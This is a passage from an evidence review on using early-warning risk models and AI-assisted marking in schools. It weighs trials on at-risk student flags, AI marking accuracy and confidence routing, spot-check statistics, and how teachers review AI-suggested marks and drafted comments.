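Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If teachers already knew which students were at risk, the school should stop paying for predictions and spend the money on support. If nobody looked at the flags, they need to appear somewhere staff already look. If staff lacked time, the school needs fewer flags or more staff. If the help students received was weak, the school needs to replace it, however good the model is. If the flags came too late, the school could try a simpler, earlier warning, even if it is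 less accurate.

The trials can separate these explanations only in part.

| Study | What it shows about the cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EWIMS | Staff were short of time, and EWIMS schools reviewed data no more often than the others | Whether staff already knew, and whether the help worked |
| Wisconsin | Staff in the analysed districts logged in, and the labels came years before graduation | Whether staff already knew, whether they had time to act, and whether the help worked |
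| Dutch university | The predictions were accurate | Which of the five explanations applies |
| Open University | Tutors looked, but many found the predictions less useful than plain data | Whether looking or intervening improved results |
| German university | Staff time and knowledge cannot explain the result, because the emails went straight to students | Whether the email was too weak or came too late |
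| Curtin University | Staff did contact students | Whether high-risk students needed different help or earlier help |

None of these studies establishes that teachers already knew which students were at risk, but a school can easily test this by comparing the software's flags with the list of expected failures that Mrs Dunne wrote before she saw any scores. If the software flags six students and she had already named five of them, she has learned of one new student, who may still be worth finding. Herodotou's *Partnering with educators to take advantage of tools* gives an example of a useful flag. An engineering student called Emma seemed to be doing well but would have failed because of an upcoming pregnancy, and a prediction led her teacher to notice a problem in time. This is a single anecdote from an evaluator of the system, so it cannot show how often this happens.

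A school can check the other explanations with a simple log of when each flag appeared, when someone opened it, what help they offered and whether the student accepted it. If staff opened 40 flags and offered help to five students, the school has no reason yet to conclude that the help doesn't work.

### Why the students at most risk may not gain the most

A risk score estimates how likely a student is to fail, not how much a particular kind of help would reduce that risk. In an invented example, a school has one tutoring place left. Tutoring would lower Owen's risk of failing from 80% to 78% and Priya's from 40% to 25%.

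The benefit to each student is

benefit = risk without help − risk with help

which is 2 percentage points for Owen and 15 for Priya. A school that ranks students by risk gives the place to Owen. If it had 100 places and filled them with students like Owen, it would expect two fewer failures, compared with 15 if it filled them with students like Priya.

Owen might gain little from tutoring because he has stopped coming to school and would miss the sessions too. He may instead need someone to find out why he is absent, and that might help him far more than tutoring would help Priya. The benefit depends on both the student and the kind of help, so a school cannot use a single ranking to decide who should get each kind of support.

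A school may also object to ranking by benefit on moral grounds, because it thinks it owes more to the students who are worst off, even when the same money would prevent more failures elsewhere. Ranking by risk is then a defensible choice, but the school should make it knowingly, since this ranking can look like a way to help as many students as possible when it puts the students most likely to fail first.

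The German and Australian trials are consistent with the idea that students at the highest risk can be hard to help. In Germany, only the previously active students responded to the email. In the Australian trial, at Curtin, the high-risk group did not benefit. The medium-risk group responded by withdrawing more often, which is not clearly a success. Neither trial establishes that schools should always prioritise medium-risk students.

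The case for targeting whole schools in Wisconsin similarly assumes that help would do about as much good for students chosen by school as for students chosen individually. Perdomo and colleagues compared the 11% of students ranked most at risk by a model using individual records with the 11% ranked most at risk by a model using only facts about their schools and districts. On average, 61% of the first group and 68% of the second graduated on time. Because neither rate is close to 100%, the researchers argue that help that raises a student's chance of graduating by, for example, five points would do about as much good in either group.

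This works only if the help has a similar effect on both groups. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed greatly between the groups they could test, but their estimates were imprecise. They also noted that the second group had better attendance and test scores and might respond better to help. If so, the less accurate model would choose students who gain more. Its main weakness is that it overlooks struggling students in good schools, although they may get more attention from staff because fewer of their classmates are at risk.

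To estimate how much extra help benefits students, a school needs to compare end-of-year results for similar students who did and didn't receive it. When more students are suitable than there are places, a lottery is a fair way to create these two groups. Equally accurate models often disagree about who is most at risk, so among students with similar scores, a lottery is little worse at finding those who need help than choosing the highest scores.

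A single school would rarely have enough students for this. It would need about 150 students with a place and 150 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 25%. Detecting Owen's drop from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 in each group. A district or a group of schools could run the first comparison, but a teacher can't conclude much from what happens to the six students in her own study session.

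### Whether a risk label lowers expectations

A high-risk label should bring help that stops the prediction from coming true, making it what Perdomo and colleagues call a self-negating prophecy. But the label may instead help the prediction come true. If Mrs Dunne sees Tess's name in red and starts asking her easier questions, Tess may learn less.

This worry comes from older research on teachers' expectations rather than from experiments with algorithmic risk labels. In the best-known study, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified about a fifth of the children as likely to make rapid progress. The researchers had actually chosen those children at random. By the end of the year, the selected children's IQ scores had risen about four points more than their classmates', with most of the difference among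 the youngest.

Later work makes a large effect seem unlikely in Mrs Dunne's case. Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments of this kind and found the effect was strongest when teachers had known the children for two weeks or less, and close to zero when they had known them longer. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that such effects are real but usually small. They thought teachers' expectations predict results mostly because they are accurate, but that self-fulfilling effects may be larger for students from stigmatised groups.

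The Pygmalion findings may not apply directly to risk labels. The experiment raised teachers' expectations, and for ethical reasons researchers have rarely told teachers that randomly chosen children are likely to fail. A negative label might have a stronger effect than a positive one, or a weaker effect if teachers respond by trying harder. Teachers might also trust a score from a state education department more than a hint from a visiting researcher.

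Some indirect evidence comes from Wisconsin, where students with nearly the same scores received different labels. The estimated effect of the worse label on graduation was positive, and the confidence interval goes down to -2 points, so the label is unlikely to have greatly reduced graduation among students near the threshold. But the estimate combines any harm from the label with any help it brought. Counsellors were also the main users, so the result provides little evidence about classroom teachers who see a student's name in red every day.

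The DEWS scores ranked students reasonably well, but they could have misled staff who read them as probabilities. A White student with a score of about 0.35 appeared to have roughly a one in three chance of graduating on time, but about 80% of such students did.

A school can limit the risk by showing flags only to staff who will act on them, and by replacing "at risk" with the facts behind it. "Missed 14 days and failed three tests" gives Mrs Dunne something to ask about without labelling Tess as a certain kind of student. The worst time to show a teacher last year's label is probably when she knows least about the student, such as in the first two weeks of the year. These precautions are easy to take, but no trial has shown that they change what teachers expect.

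### From flag to action

The American Institutes for Research (2024) guide to EWIMS has schools give staff clear roles before anyone looks at data. This is sensible because a flag shown to five teachers can easily end up being nobody's responsibility. The school should name one person for each flagged student and allow no more flags than those people can handle. For Tess, that person is Mrs Dunne.

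1. Check the record. Mrs Dunne sees that ten of Tess's 14 absences came from the broken wrist, and that the model would not have flagged her without them. The flag was misleading, but the three failed tests are real and Mrs Dunne still has a reason to talk to her.

2. Speak with the student before choosing any help. Mrs Dunne should start with the tests and leave out the score, which Tess can do nothing with. Tess may say that she missed the lessons on forces and has been lost since, or she may mention a problem at home that no school record contains. If the contact is by phone, a little preparation helps. In a pilot with 228 students at Sheffield Hallam University, described by TASO, a British organisation that evaluates support for students, callers found that students were unlikely to answer unless they had first received a text message.

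3. Choose a support that fits the reason and has evidence behind it. For missed lessons, tutoring is a good candidate. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, which is large for education. The same tutoring would not help much if Tess were missing school to look after her brother. When the school has nothing suitable to offer, Mrs Dunne should say so in the record, because managers need to know what is missing.

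4. Record what happened. A short note is enough: the date, the reason for the flag, the help Mrs Dunne offered, whether Tess accepted it and when to check again. Without notes like these, the school will be in Wisconsin's position, with years of predictions and no way of telling what anyone did about them.

5. Remove the flag when it is out of date. Mrs Dunne should clear it if the reason turns out to be wrong or the problem has passed. Otherwise it should disappear after a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, unless new data or a teacher renews it. The red name should not follow Tess into next year's class, although the note about the help she received may be useful to her next teacher.

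Step two also has to work for students the software never flags. Every model misses some students who will fail, and Mrs Dunne should be able to offer one of them a study place without having to explain why the software hadn't flagged him.

The flags should arrive early enough for these steps to help. In the trial at Nottingham Trent University, also described by TASO, first-year students triggered an alert after ten days with no activity on the university's systems, and older students after 14. This kind of alert needs no complex model, and someone can phone the student that week. A model that relies on December marks may be more accurate but leave much less time to help.

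A school should flag a student only if a named person has time to respond and a suitable form of help to offer, and it should give every flag an expiry date. Moderate evidence suggests that flags alone are not enough. The Dutch experiment found no benefit, the Wisconsin estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and EWIMS improved attendance and reduced course failure without putting more students on track to graduate. The evidence for choosing students by likely benefit is weaker, because few trials have measured which students gain from which kind of help. The five steps and the expiry date are based on argument, and no trial has tested them together.

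## Dividing marking between AI and the teacher

A teacher who carefully checks every suggested mark saves little time. To save more, a school has to divide the work, so that software marks what it marks well and the teacher does the rest. England's rules on AI marking limit dividing the work this way for regulated qualifications.

### How accurate AI marks are

AI does worst on long essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates. The researchers checked whether each AI mark fell in the same degree class (first, 2:1, 2:2, third or fail) as the examiners' moderated mark. The classes matched 63% of the time for essays from Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan. The rate across all 761 essays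 is about 44%, below the university's summary figure of around half, because most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan.

The researchers suspect that the three rates differ because the range of grades was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. If 60% of a group's essays deserve a 2:1, a program that gives every essay a 2:1 is right 60% of the time without reading any of them. The models' marks also tended toward the middle. On average, they scored essays that examiners had given 75 several points lower, and essays given 50 several points higher. They also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences.

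Running the models again would not have exposed these errors, because each model gave the same or similar marks every time. Checking the marks against a second model would not have helped much either, because the models agreed with each other far more than with the examiners.

Short written answers look more promising, although the evidence is older and less direct. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 2023/24 with 271 students and 3,080 answers. The instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers to each question, then GPT-4 marked the rest using the instructor's criteria, with the marked answers as examples.

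The evidence on the quality of the marks is indirect. Overall, AI marks correlated with students' results on other questions about as strongly as human marks did, though this varied between classes. Students requested regrades for only 1.4% of answers, and slightly more often for human-marked answers. No student asked for a lower mark, so regrade requests can't be used to detect overly generous marking.

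*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) compared marking by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash with instructors' marking on 600 photographed answers to five questions from two university courses. The models agreed with the instructors on 87% to 99% of rubric items, depending on the question and the model. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement, at about 95%, and misreading the page caused 87% of its errors. It sometimes reported a correct answer that the student had not written, and its errors favoured the student by 2.5 to 1.

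Reporting accuracy per rubric item makes the marks look more reliable than they are, because students care about the whole mark. On one exam question with five rubric items, the best model marked 89% of the items correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all five right on only 56% of answers. The true figure may be higher, because errors probably cluster on blurred pages.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. The system marked most routine problems accurately but had trouble with diagrams and with giving consistent partial credit.

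Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used GPT-5 to mark the open questions in 342 first-year exams at ETH Zurich. They compared its totals with the teaching assistants' and found an R² of 0.85. R² measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit. They judged 0.85 good enough for low-stakes feedback but too low for high-stakes exams. Software that gave every student two marks too many would still have an R² of 1, so a school should also ask for the average difference between the software's marks and the human markers'.

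One of the exams shows a kind of AI marking error that a mathematics teacher would want to look for. A strong student made a sign error and then worked correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant took off a point for the sign error, credited the work that followed, and gave 2 points. GPT-5 gave 1 point because it generally failed to credit correct work based on an earlier mistake.

Laboratory reports mix text with equations, graphs and tables, so the AI's accuracy varies from one part of a report to another. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports*, Abreu, Stari and Martí (2026) draw on a Uruguayan course whose staff tried a series of OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4, on reports about reaction time. They conclude that the AI's scores are not interchangeable with the teachers'. They consider the stated objectives the safest part of a report to leave to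 the AI, and want teachers to concentrate on the calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties.

Part of the problem arises before marking, when software converts the report into a form the model can use. This conversion can drop a minus sign or an axis label, and the model then marks the student down for omitting something that is on the page. Abreu and colleagues recommend instructing the model to quote the passage behind each score and to flag any evidence it can't read. These precautions are sensible, but they are based on experience in one course, which is weaker support than a measured rate of agreement.

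### Why one human marker is an imperfect benchmark

Most of these comparisons treat a human mark as the right answer, so software that reproduced all the teacher's mistakes would seem perfect. Suppose a teacher marks 85% of answers correctly, the software marks 95% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on about 81% of answers, so the software will seem only about 81% accurate even though it is better than the teacher.

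In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experienced markers grade the same 30 answers to each of six questions at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. When both markers worked unaided, their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on weighted kappa, a measure that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

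On one question, agreement between a human marker and GPT-5.1 fell to 0.50. Both human markers had been applying a step that was missing from the written marking key. Either an incomplete key or a bad model can cause low agreement, and someone has to read the disputed answers to find out which did.

The benchmark also depends on whether the markers have already seen the AI's mark. Some of the highest agreement with the AI in Brussels came from markers who could see its score and reasons, and this could be partly due to anchoring. It is fairer to compare the AI with people marking unaided, who typically differed from it by one point out of ten, about as much as they differed from each other. But in about 3% of comparisons, the AI's mark differed from a person's by more than any two people's marks differed.

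A school can run a small version of this test by having two teachers separately mark 50 old answers without seeing the AI's marks. If the teachers' marks differ from the software's no more than they differ from each other, the software marks that kind of question about as well as a colleague. Where all three disagree, the rubric probably needs revising.

### A full workflow for mathematics tests

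Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also describe the whole process, from writing a question to returning the marks. They used the system for six ten-minute tests in two undergraduate courses. Together the tests could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20, so the stakes were low.

Staff first write a full solution to each question and a marking key. The key took the most revision because the model followed it literally. An early version gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the model credited any factorisation on the page, even one unrelated to the problem. The team learned to break each solution into steps worth two or three points and to list the other valid methods.

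Students write their answers in printed boxes. Software scans the sheets, cuts out the boxes and removes anything that identifies the student. GPT-5.1 then receives the question, the solution, the key and the image of the answer, and marks the answer five separate times.

The system takes the highest of the five scores as the provisional mark, because the team considers marking too low more harmful than marking too high. Scores of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 9 would give a provisional mark of 9. The software flags answers whose scores vary this much, but the team found no cut-off that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation. Flagging variation can also miss an error when all five scores are identical, because they can all rest on the same misread digit.

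For this reason, a person reviews every answer alongside the five scores and the model's reasons, then accepts or changes the mark. Teaching assistants also mark a random selection without seeing the AI's scores, to check whether those scores bias the reviewers' marks. The software's error rate does not measure how well teachers catch wrong suggestions during such a review.

Six markers graded some answers with the AI's help and others without it. The help reduced marking time by 23.3% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be almost nothing or quite large. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of about 16%. Two markers were slower with the AI when they used it first, though both were faster with it in their second round.

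The timings cover only the marking, after a warm-up, and leave out writing and revising the key, scanning, and checking student numbers that the software had misread. At four minutes an exercise, a saving of 23% would give Mrs Dunne about 26 minutes for her whole class, which she could easily spend on the key. With 300 students, the same percentage would save more than four and a half hours, and she could use the key again the next year. This kind of system is much better suited to large courses and departments that share tests than to one teacher with one class.

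### Sending only the doubtful answers to a teacher

A school can save more time if the teacher doesn't have to review every answer. In confidence routing, the system accepts an AI mark when some measure of confidence is above a threshold, and sends the remaining answers to a person.

Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, tried this on a thermodynamics exam taken by 252 ETH students who agreed to take part. GPT-4o read the handwriting and GPT-4 Turbo did the marking. The researchers then asked of each mark whether it was surprising, given how the student had done on the rest of the exam and how other students had done on that rubric item. The method estimates the chance that a student earns the item as

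p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker students. If the AI's score is s, between 0 and 1, the uncertainty is the gap between s and p. The system accepts the mark if the gap is below a chosen limit. It can do all this before anyone has marked a single answer by hand, since it estimates θ, a and b from the AI's own marks.

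A stricter limit gives better marks and leaves more work for people. The calculus study used the same method.

| Exam | AI marks accepted | R² with teaching assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics, looser setting | About 50% | 0.91 |
| Thermodynamics, stricter setting | About 20% | 0.96 |
| Calculus, no routing | 100% | 0.85 |
| Calculus, looser setting | 81% | 0.89 |
| Calculus, stricter setting | About 30% | 0.95 |

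Kortemeyer and colleagues considered only the 30% in the last row ready for real use. They chose these settings already knowing the teaching assistants' marks, which they assumed were all correct. A school would have to set its threshold on one exam and hope it worked on the next.

The method also protects strong students better than weak ones from wrongly losing marks. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the software wrongly gives zero to two correct answers on an item with a = 1 and b = 0. A strong student (θ = 2) has a 0.88 chance of earning the item, so the gap is 0.88 and a teacher will see the answer. A weak student (θ = −1.5) has a 0.18 chance, so the gap is within the limit. The system accepts the zero, and the student loses credit for a correct answer.

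Kortemeyer and Nöhl include an optional rule that only a person may mark an item wrong, which would help this student. The stricter calculus setting applies much the same rule, which is one reason it leaves so much for people to mark. Undeserved credit can still go unnoticed, especially for strong students, because they are expected to get high marks.

Simpler routing may work nearly as well. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving AI the text answers and chemical equations and leaving graphs and complex problems to people. Adding a filter based on surprising marks improved the results only slightly. Teachers can understand a rule about question types and explain it to a student, which helps if the student appeals.

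A school can also divide marking by result, with the AI identifying passing exams and teachers marking the rest. In an earlier study of the thermodynamics exam, *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) found that the AI was precise in identifying exams that passed, but people still had to mark those with failing grades. Teachers then spend their time on the exams where a mistake would harm the student most, but this works only if the mark is used just to decide who passes.

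### What a spot check can find

Suppose a science department has 1,000 short answers to mark. The software's marks are final for the 700 answers where its confidence is high, and teachers mark the other 300. If 2% of those 700 marks are wrong, 14 answers will keep the wrong mark.

Mrs Dunne decides to check 50 of the 700 at random. She should expect to find one error, but she may well find none. For that to happen, all 14 wrong marks must be among the 650 she didn't choose. The chance is

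650/700 × 649/699 × … × 637/687

which has 14 terms and comes to about 0.35. So about a third of the time, she will see a clean sample and conclude that the marking is fine.

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that the marks are accurate. Even if 40 of the 700 marks were wrong, she would find none of them about one time in 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14 errors, she would have to check about 134 answers. Finding one would not tell her where the other 13 are.

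Whether 14 errors are too many depends on how the marks are used and how many errors a teacher would make instead. A tired teacher marking all 700 might make more. The errors hardly matter on a practice quiz. But if the marks decide who moves up to the higher class, 14 students could be put in the wrong class without anyone noticing, so a teacher should read all the work.

Spot checks are more useful when the teacher marks the sampled answers before seeing the AI's marks, and when the sample includes every question and both high and low scores. If she finds an error, she should look for its cause. A misread digit may affect one student, but a badly worded line in the key can affect everyone who used a particular method, in which case she should re-mark all the accepted answers to that question. She also has to repeat the check for each new test, because a 2% error rate on last term's questions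 is weak evidence of the rate on this term's.

### Splitting the cases instead of assisting with all of them

Routing gives some answers to the software and the rest to the teacher. More commonly, the teacher sees a suggested mark for every answer. An experiment in radiology suggests that this can be worse than routing, even though a person is always involved.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The benchmark for accuracy was the pooled judgement of five other experts. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident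 and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and treating the two as independent evidence when both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI both suspect an illness because of the same faint shadow, she has only one reason to suspect it but may act as if she had two.

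Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. Because assistance also saved almost no time, the best arrangement gave most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. For one common finding, it involved radiologists in about half the cases if missing the finding would be very harmful. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help.

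Parts of this apply to marking. Fluent, confident writing can raise both a teacher's mark and a language model's. If the model suggests 8 out of 10 for a polished essay with a thin argument, a teacher who also liked the style may take the 8 as confirmation. When the software sends Mrs Dunne an answer because its confidence is low, the radiology result is a reason to hide its mark until she has given hers.

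Other parts carry over less well to marking. A teacher can compare a suggested mark with the rubric line by line, whereas a radiologist usually can't check the AI's probability. Assistance also saved some time in the Brussels tests. The radiology AI was better than most of the people using it, which nobody has shown for essay marking. It also gave a probability with every prediction, while a language model's mark comes with no equally reliable sign of when to trust it. The researchers warn that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. The case for splitting the marking is therefore reasonable for short answers with a clear key, but weak for essays.

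For essays, the school can have the teacher mark first and then have software compare its own mark with hers. The Cambridge-led team suggests using large differences to pick out essays for another human assessor to review. This takes extra time, but it gives a second opinion to teachers who mark alone and seldom get one.

### What teachers want behind an AI mark

Teachers differ in how much marking they are willing to hand over to AI. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. Six of the teachers accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with marking quizzes, three would use AI only for ideas or checking, and three refused to use it. The remaining teacher's position was unclear.

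The teachers who accepted AI marking and explained their conditions wanted it to follow a set standard. One private-school teacher accepted it for multiple-choice questions, and for other work only if the model had the full rubric. He kept these conditions even when short of time. According to the researchers, teachers delegate work when something outside the model, such as a rubric or textbook, defines a correct result and they can check the model's output against it.

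Several government-school teachers, however, refused to let AI mark even quizzes that had answer keys. Only one of the six government-school teachers accepted substantial help with marking, compared with four of the five in private schools. Those who refused expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort and to see AI marking as a shortcut. More accurate software would not address this concern, but telling students what the teacher checked and changed might. The one student interviewed accepted AI wording in feedback if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that the teacher had pasted in unread.

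The government-school teachers also had less support for checking AI output, and one of them taught classes of 50 to 70. The study is small and records what people said they did or would do, so it can't show how common these attitudes are, even in Punjab.

Farooq and colleagues propose that software ask for the standard before it produces anything, and then show each output beside that standard. Their proposal is mainly about lesson plans and question papers, but it suits marking well. Mrs Dunne would enter her rubric first. For Tess's exercise, the screen would then show the criterion for evidence, the suggested 1 out of 4 and the sentence that mark was based on, so she could easily spot the mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether this layout leads to more accurate marks.

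A school should share marking with AI only on question types where it has compared the software with at least two teachers marking unaided, and should leave essays and anything the software reads badly to people. If it accepts some marks without review, it should decide beforehand how many errors it can tolerate and check a sample large enough to detect when errors exceed that limit. The evidence for dividing marking by question type is moderate, because several studies find the same weaknesses but nearly all the evidence comes from universities. The evidence for routing answers by the AI's confidence is weaker, because it comes largely from a few exams at one university. The argument for hiding the AI's mark on doubtful answers comes from radiology.

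## Reviewing marks and comments that AI has drafted

However a school divides its marking, teachers will have to review marks and comments that AI has produced. Mrs Dunne's software has suggested a 5 for Tess's exercise and can also draft a comment. She can check both against Tess's work, which she couldn't do with the risk score. But a teacher who has the evidence may still fail to correct a mistake, and a mistake in a comment can be harder to notice than one in a mark.

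### A wrong mark with the right answer beside it

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well teachers correct a wrong mark when the right one is easy to work out. In an online survey, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair, while the rest saw one with a single right answer, for which 5 was too lenient and 2 was fair.

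The survey told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI grading system had. The researchers had in fact chosen it themselves, and assigned the label at random. Each teacher then entered the mark she thought the exercise deserved. The researchers measured

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

so a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

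| | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for factors such as age, subject and county. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%, and both figures are defensible.

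If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark of 8, these averages would mean that 46% kept the colleague's mark and 53% kept the AI's. Real marks varied more, so these percentages only give a sense of scale. Most of the shortfall from 8 occurred even when teachers believed a person had given the mark.

The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone doesn't show that teachers treat the two sources alike. But when the researchers analysed both scenarios together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them, so the direction of the error probably matters.

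Harsh errors of this kind are realistic, since the models in the Cambridge-led test of university essays marked the strongest work several points too low. A student who deserves an 8 and gets a 5 has a reason to appeal but may not know that the mark is too low.

### How much of this is anchoring

Anchoring could explain why teachers fell short of the fair mark even when they thought the suggested 5 came from a colleague. The paper says that teachers anchored strongly on the recommendation, but it can't establish this because every teacher saw a 5 and nobody marked the same exercise without a suggested mark.

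Teachers might have departed from the fair mark even without the 5. A teacher might think that some of the five answers deserved more weight than others, or give part of a mark for a near miss. Many teachers are also reluctant to give anyone a 2. Such generosity would help explain why the gaps were larger when the 5 was too lenient. Generosity and the 5 would both raise a teacher's mark when the fair mark was 2, but when it was 8, the 5 would lower the mark while generosity raised it.

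Measuring how much a suggested mark influences teachers would require a third group who saw no suggestion. Suppose the teachers who saw the AI's harsh 5 gave 6.4 on average. An average of 7.4 in the third group would mean the suggestion lowered the student's mark by a full point, while an average of 6.4 would mean it had no effect. The published results are compatible with both. They show the effect of attributing a suggested mark to AI instead of a colleague, but not the effect of showing teachers a suggested mark at all.

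The survey also differed from ordinary marking. It typically took about seven minutes, each teacher marked a single exercise, and no student's grade depended on the result. The teachers were also older and better qualified than Greek teachers in general. Mrs Dunne has no list of which of Tess's answers are right, and she may reach Tess's page after 20 others, so she could well miss more than the surveyed teachers did. But she knows Tess and will have to face her on Monday, which may make her more careful.

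### Who deferred to the AI, and why

The extra gap for harsh AI marks was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly. The gap was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. It was 0.39 for men and 0.26 for women, a difference that could easily be chance.

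The results do not establish that young, confident teachers are worse than others at reviewing AI marks. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. Goulas and colleagues note that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, and advise caution. A school should not use these results to choose reviewers by age or confidence. They do suggest that being comfortable with technology does not prevent a teacher from reviewing AI marks poorly.

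The paper's explanation for the extra gap is less convincing than the gap itself. After entering their marks, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, fairness, responsibility, intent and how well they could understand its reasoning. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect ran through each rating. For ability, they calculated

indirect effect = a × b

where a is how much the AI label changes the rating of ability, and b is how much the gap changes with each extra point of rated ability. For harsh marks the result was 0.218, about 73% of the total effect. The paper concludes that teachers left the harsh mark alone because they thought the AI was more competent.

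The same paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, so *a* is negative. For *a* × *b* to be positive, *b* must also be negative, which would mean that teachers who thought less of the marker corrected its mark less. This is the reverse of the paper's explanation. The researchers point out that the gap in perceived ability was smaller when the AI's mark was harsh, and suggest that harshness can look like competence. But teachers still rated the AI below a colleague, and the explanation requires them to rate it higher.

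The order of the questions adds to the doubt, because teachers rated the marker after deciding on the mark. A teacher who had just let a 5 stand may have rated the marker kindly to justify her decision, in which case the decision caused the rating. The paper attributes 73% of the effect to ratings of ability and 47% to ratings of responsibility. These shares total more than 100%, so they can't simply be added together. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

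It is therefore unclear why teachers deferred. Perhaps they assumed that the software was following a marking scheme they hadn't seen, or felt more at ease correcting a person. The reason matters for what a school does next, because Goulas and colleagues recommend designing tools to signal competence and accountability. If teachers deferred because they saw the software as competent, that advice could make them defer even more. Goulas and colleagues also propose a better test, varying what teachers learn about the marker's past accuracy to see whether they override the marker more often.

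The effect occurred even though the teachers were generally sceptical about AI. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.03 on willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 on whether doing so was ethically acceptable.

### Drafts that get more comments written

The usual problem with comments is that teachers don't have time to write them, so a drafted comment has to be compared with no comment as well as with a good one.

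Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, ran a randomised experiment in a machine learning course at a private American university, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The assistants had to grade every answer, but comments were optional and had always been rare. After grading an answer, the assistant clicked a button. For a random half of the answers, this brought up a draft comment from OpenAI's o4-mini, which the assistant could use, edit or ignore. One assistant marked all the answers to each question, so the experiment compared answers marked by the same person.

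Across four homework assignments and 2,828 answers, the drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). This figure may underestimate the effect, because some assistants saved drafts they liked and reused them for answers that came without a draft. Even with a draft, only about a third of answers received a comment.

The drafts did not make commenting faster. Assistants spent about the same time per character with or without a draft, and since they wrote more comments with drafts, they probably spent more time in total. In interviews, they said that the drafts helped them put into words what they had already noticed. Students rated the usefulness of the comments at 3.48 out of 5 when the assistant had seen a draft and 3.47 otherwise. These ratings are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only the comments that students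 chose to rate, and a student may find a comment useful without knowing that it is wrong.

When an AI draft was available, assistants used it, edited or not, for 54% of their comments. Graduate assistants used drafts for 82% of their comments and stayed close to the wording, while undergraduate assistants used them for 41%. Yet the graduate assistants rated the drafts less useful, so reviewers can send most of a draft even when they don't find it very useful. Use also fell from 60% on the first assignment to 34% on the last, as assistants' other work increased. A school that tries drafted comments for two weeks in September may therefore overestimate how much its staff will use them later.

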